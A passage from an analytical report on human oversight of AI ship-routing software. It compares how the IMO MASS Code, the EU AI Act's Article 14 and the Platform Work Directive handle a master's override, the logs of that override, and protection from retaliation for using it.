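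Override logs need protection because a company could use them as pretexts for removing a master. Horizon had one accident to cite against Loftus. If a master spent 180 days a year at sea, received one route recommendation a day and accepted 84% of them, the rate Sofar Ocean reported for one operator, the log would show about 29 rejections a year, each with a price attached. A manager who wanted to remove him for another reason could probably find several that looked foolish in hindsight.

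A ban on using these logs to discipline masters would need exceptions. Accident investigators should see the full record, and a company must be able to remove a master who repeatedly makes careless decisions. The panel of outside masters suggested earlier could review a suspect pattern, and a dismissal could rest on its finding rather than on the raw number of rejections. The master should also be free to use the log in his defence. Loftus's emails from the storm recorded both the demands for drug tests and his refusals, and without them he would have had to rely much more on his testimony against the superintendent's.

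## What rules on human oversight of AI systems require

Captain Loftus resisted his company's demands during the storm and lost his command almost 12 weeks later. Rules on human oversight of AI mainly cover the decision itself rather than what happens to the person afterwards. They are meant to ensure that a person can understand, stop and overrule an automated system. The IMO has written such rules for ships, and the European Union has written them for AI in general and for companies that manage workers through apps.

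### Which ships the MASS Code covers

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets standards for cargo ships that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Like the ISM Code, it uses "should" throughout, but its provisions are only recommendations because no treaty yet makes them binding.

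The MASS Code applies only to ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, and only where the flag State considers other rules impracticable or insufficient (paragraph I/2.1). The preamble adds that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". Software that only advises the master of an ordinary ship therefore almost certainly falls outside the Code.

The definitions leave a little room for argument. Equipment is autonomous if its makers designed it to determine "control actions" without human intervention, and control actions include acquiring and analysing information, which a routing program does continually. But a flag State would still have to find the existing rules insufficient, and it has little reason to, since SOLAS already requires the master to plan the voyage. The MASS Code also defines an override as taking over a function under autonomous or remote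 operation, so a master who declines a recommended route is not performing an override.

Software that adjusts the ship's speed by itself is a harder case. The MASS Code should apply to individual autonomous functions even when a crew on board handles everything else, so a flag State could apply it to automatic speed control on such a ship.

### What the MASS Code gives the master

Under paragraph II/8.7, the people responsible for operating the ship should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. A human master should be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene, whatever the degree of automation.

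Paragraph II/10.7 turns these aims into requirements for software. The software should supply accurate, timely and unambiguous information. Operators should be able to check its performance at any time and take over quickly enough to minimise risk. *El Faro*'s weather program would probably not have met the first requirement, because the storm positions it gave were outdated.

The most useful clause for the veto is in the chapter on navigation. Under this clause, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has verified and approved it. Requiring approval first could give the master of a highly automated ship a better default than the master of an ordinary ship with automatic speed control.

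A master can still come to approve plans out of habit. If the system revised the plan every two hours and the master spent ten minutes checking each revision, the checks would take two hours a day. A master who spent one minute on each would leave the same record of approvals. The clause does not require the system to show a second route or the uncertainty in the forecast, which would make the checks more useful. A flag State may also agree to waive the chapter that contains the clause.

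The MASS Code includes something close to the fixed weather limits suggested earlier for routing software. The design documents for each autonomous system should state the conditions in which it works safely, including the maximum wind speed and wave height, and the flag State considers these when it certifies the ship. Changing these limits later should require repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment, so a charterer could not just raise a wave limit from six metres to seven on a screen. But the limits describe what the equipment can handle and, as with any fixed limit, people can come to treat them as a target.

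The clause on the master's authority is much shorter. Under paragraph II/11.2.3.5, a company preparing its safety management system should consider "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master". The next item on the list is emotional pressure on the people involved. The MASS Code does not explain how to maintain the principle or relieve the pressure. Section 5.2 of the ISM Code still applies, so the clause leaves the master's existing authority unchanged.

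### A master ashore

Paragraph II/14.2.1 allows the master to work from a remote operations centre on land, but if there are people on board, the master should be on board too. Several masters may command the ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. Each should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over.

A master ashore does not share the ship's danger. If he stood to lose only $2 million in an accident, instead of the $5 million in the earlier calculation, and the risk to his job stayed the same, he would order the detour only when the chance of an accident reached 0.4%, up from 0.16%. Accepting more risk is partly reasonable when nobody is on board, but a ship without a crew can still hit a ferry or spill its fuel on a reef.

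Taking turns in command may also weaken the veto. A master who orders an early, cheap detour has to answer for its cost, and has less reason to order it if a colleague will be in command by the time the weather turns bad. Even with a careful handover, the second master learns about the storm too late to take the cheaper detour. Professional pride may be enough to make the first master act anyway, and a company could help by having both masters approve any route that crosses a handover.

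According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties. A company that divides these duties among several masters and remote operators will have to settle most of the details itself.

### Logs that may expire before the dispute

Under paragraph II/9.10, records should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. The ship or the centre should keep them for at least 30 days and give them to the flag State and accident investigators on request.

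Thirty days may be enough for an accident inquiry, which starts at once, but employment and charter disputes take longer. Loftus was removed 83 days after the storm, and the Japanese arbitration was still at the evidence-gathering stage after six months. A company that kept records for only the minimum period could have deleted the forecast and the rejected plan before the master knew he needed them.

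The paragraph also does not stop the company from using the records against the master, and it gives him no right to a copy. A longer period would therefore help only if he had access too.

### The capability gap

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which the master named as responsible may lack the information, time, authority or means of intervention that the responsibility requires. The MASS Code always names a master, so at least for the ship's operation it avoids the problem lawyers often worry about, that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous system causes harm.

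He divides real control into four parts. The master needs information good enough to judge whether a proposal is reliable, though not an account of every computational step. There must be time to act before the system does. The master, remote operators, crew and company need clear lines of authority. Finally, investigators must be able to determine afterwards whether intervention was realistically possible.

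His example of rescue at sea shows the gap. The law of the sea requires flag States to make masters help people in distress. A master ashore can order an uncrewed ship to sail towards a lifeboat, but the order is of little use if the ship cannot bring anyone on board. Flag States must also exercise effective control over their ships, so a State that approved such an arrangement might fail in its duty.

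The argument, a reading of legal texts, explains well why a title is not enough. It fits the *Hoegh Osaka*, whose chief officer received the final cargo figures too late to use them before departure, but not Loftus, who had every capability on the list and still lost his command. Leite Neves da Luz includes authority among the things a master needs but does not discuss the consequences a master may face for using it.

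### The timetable to a binding code

The IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026). Several governments told the committee in May that this was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to revisit it.

Before then, governments will collect evidence in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The U.S. Coast Guard expects this evidence to show where the MASS Code needs changes. In May, the committee's working group ran out of time to design the phase, and IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) sets the next session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the framework does not exist yet. The committee has also deferred to this phase a Saudi Arabian proposal on how people and automation interact.

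Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to test more than whether voyages finish without accidents. He suggests examining lost connections, competing alerts from several ships, transfers of command and attempts to override the system under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine voyages because they show where the master can no longer exercise authority.

His tests would identify masters who could not intervene, but would miss those who could have and chose not to. The working group's tasks for December include a reporting template, so it could easily add questions about how often masters rejected or changed a voyage plan and whether those masters still had their posts a year later. With few autonomous ships in service, the answers would not support firm statistics for some time, but they would start a record that conventional shipping never kept.

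### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. The overseer must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

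Unlike the MASS Code, Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. It requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions dismissal.

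Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products or their safety components. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

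Commercial routing tools will probably fall outside the rules as well. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the product route applies only if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Under the July amendments, software used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" is not a safety component. The supplier's stated purpose matters a great deal, so a company that sells its program as a way to save fuel has a strong argument for exclusion.

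There is an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A master could argue that this covers software that sends a ship into a hurricane. The supplier would reply that its program only advises and that the master makes the final decision. That reply would help keep the software outside a law meant to ensure human control. It would be harder to make for suppliers who also advertise that their software lowers risk at sea.

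Even if an AI tool on the bridge counted as a safety component, Article 14 would not fully apply to it. The Act places marine equipment among the products that have their own safety laws. The EU must take the oversight requirements into account when it writes future technical standards for these products, but the requirements do not bind suppliers directly.

The other route to high-risk status depends on how people use the system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) mentions employment and critical infrastructure among the listed areas, and notes that not every system in them is high-risk. The infrastructure entry covers road traffic and utilities but not shipping. The employment entry is more likely to apply to shipping, because it includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

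A routing platform that records how often each master accepts its advice might fit that description, if it uses AI to do so and the supplier intends companies to judge masters by the result. The scoring part of the software could then be high-risk even if the routing part was not. But the overseer under Article 14 would be the manager who reads the score, and that manager would have to be able to disregard it. This might help a master whose manager is sympathetic. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples of what counts as high-risk, and an example about monitoring transport workers would clarify masters' position more than another example about safety components.

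Where Article 14 does apply, regulators will need to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a screen has a reject button, while testers running an experiment could plant faulty recommendations, as in the simulator test suggested earlier. Ship audits seldom get beyond the written statement of the master's authority, which is a reason to prefer experiments.

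### A directive that protects the overseer

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. It requires them to employ enough staff to oversee those systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

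The other two sets of rules lack this protection. If an app suspends a courier for slow deliveries during a flood and an employee of the platform reverses the decision, the platform may not punish the employee for doing so. A similar rule would have helped naviHealth's staff, if STAT's report about their target was right.

The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. A delivery target that a courier could meet only by speeding would probably break this rule. The rule addresses the problem of an impossible arrival time more closely than anything in the MASS Code or Article 14.

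EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so the protection is new. In a country that missed the deadline, employees generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until it becomes national law. Even with a law in place, an overseer may find it difficult to prove that they were dismissed for overriding the system.

The directive does not protect ships' masters, because neither a shipping company that employs a crew nor a supplier of routing advice is a digital labour platform. A platform's overseer reviews decisions about other people, whereas a master oversees software whose records the company can use to judge him. A master would therefore need both the overseer's protection and the courier's.

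### What the three sets of rules leave out

The table compares the rules as they would apply to someone they cover. "Nothing" means the rules have no provision aimed at the problem.

| Rules | Technical ability to override | Information and time | Protection from retaliation | Who bears the cost | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (not binding) | Simple, independent controls that work immediately | Both | Nothing | Nothing | Flag State reviews weather limits; nothing on arrival times |
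| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Power to disregard, override, reverse or stop | Information; no explicit rule on time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platform Work Directive | Authority to override | Training and enough staff | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | Nothing | No undue pressure on workers; nothing on who sets targets |

The cost column is empty throughout. This hardly matters for a platform, because the company that employs the overseer also pays for the override. On a chartered ship, the master works for one company, but a detour costs another company money. If the charterer deducts $24,400 from the hire, the owner has reason to be annoyed with the master, even if no one is allowed to dismiss him.

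The target column is nearly empty. None of these rules requires the company to let the arrival time change when the route changes. A master could have a working override button, a current forecast and an hour to think, and still have to explain why the ship will miss its berth.

### Should oversight rules deal with commercial pressure?

There is a good case for leaving those columns empty. A software supplier can build a working control but cannot prevent a shipping company from dismissing a master. An engineer who inspects an autonomous ship cannot judge whether a detour led to a dismissal two months later. Labour courts and arbitrators already judge such questions, and they can hear the company's side. Charterers also need protection from wasteful detours, and a blanket immunity in a safety code would not provide it.

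The Platform Work Directive partly supports this division, because it is a labour law. The EU adopted it in the same year as the AI Act and gave each law a different purpose. This arrangement works for an overseer whom both laws cover.

Most masters can override an AI system but are not protected from retaliation if they do. IMO's Resolution A.443(XI) left their protection from dismissal to governments, and the revised ISM guidelines will not be able to provide it. Leaving retaliation to labour law is reasonable where such a law exists and a master can use it. Elsewhere, the risk of dismissal gives masters a reason not to use the override.

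The division is also not entirely clean, because the same software can give the master control and create pressure not to use it. The designer who adds a reject button also decides whether pressing it sends the office the master's name and the cost of the rejection. A safety regulator can reasonably examine that design choice without ruling on anyone's dismissal.

Contract law is better suited to deciding who pays, because charters differ and the parties can agree on a price in advance. Protection from retaliation fits better in oversight rules, at least as a condition of approval. The MASS Code already allows a flag State to attach operating conditions when it approves an autonomous ship. One condition could be a written company policy that nobody will discipline a master, or refuse to rehire him, for rejecting a voyage plan in good faith. A flag State could require this now, without waiting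 for 2032, and its auditors could check what happened to the last master who rejected a plan.
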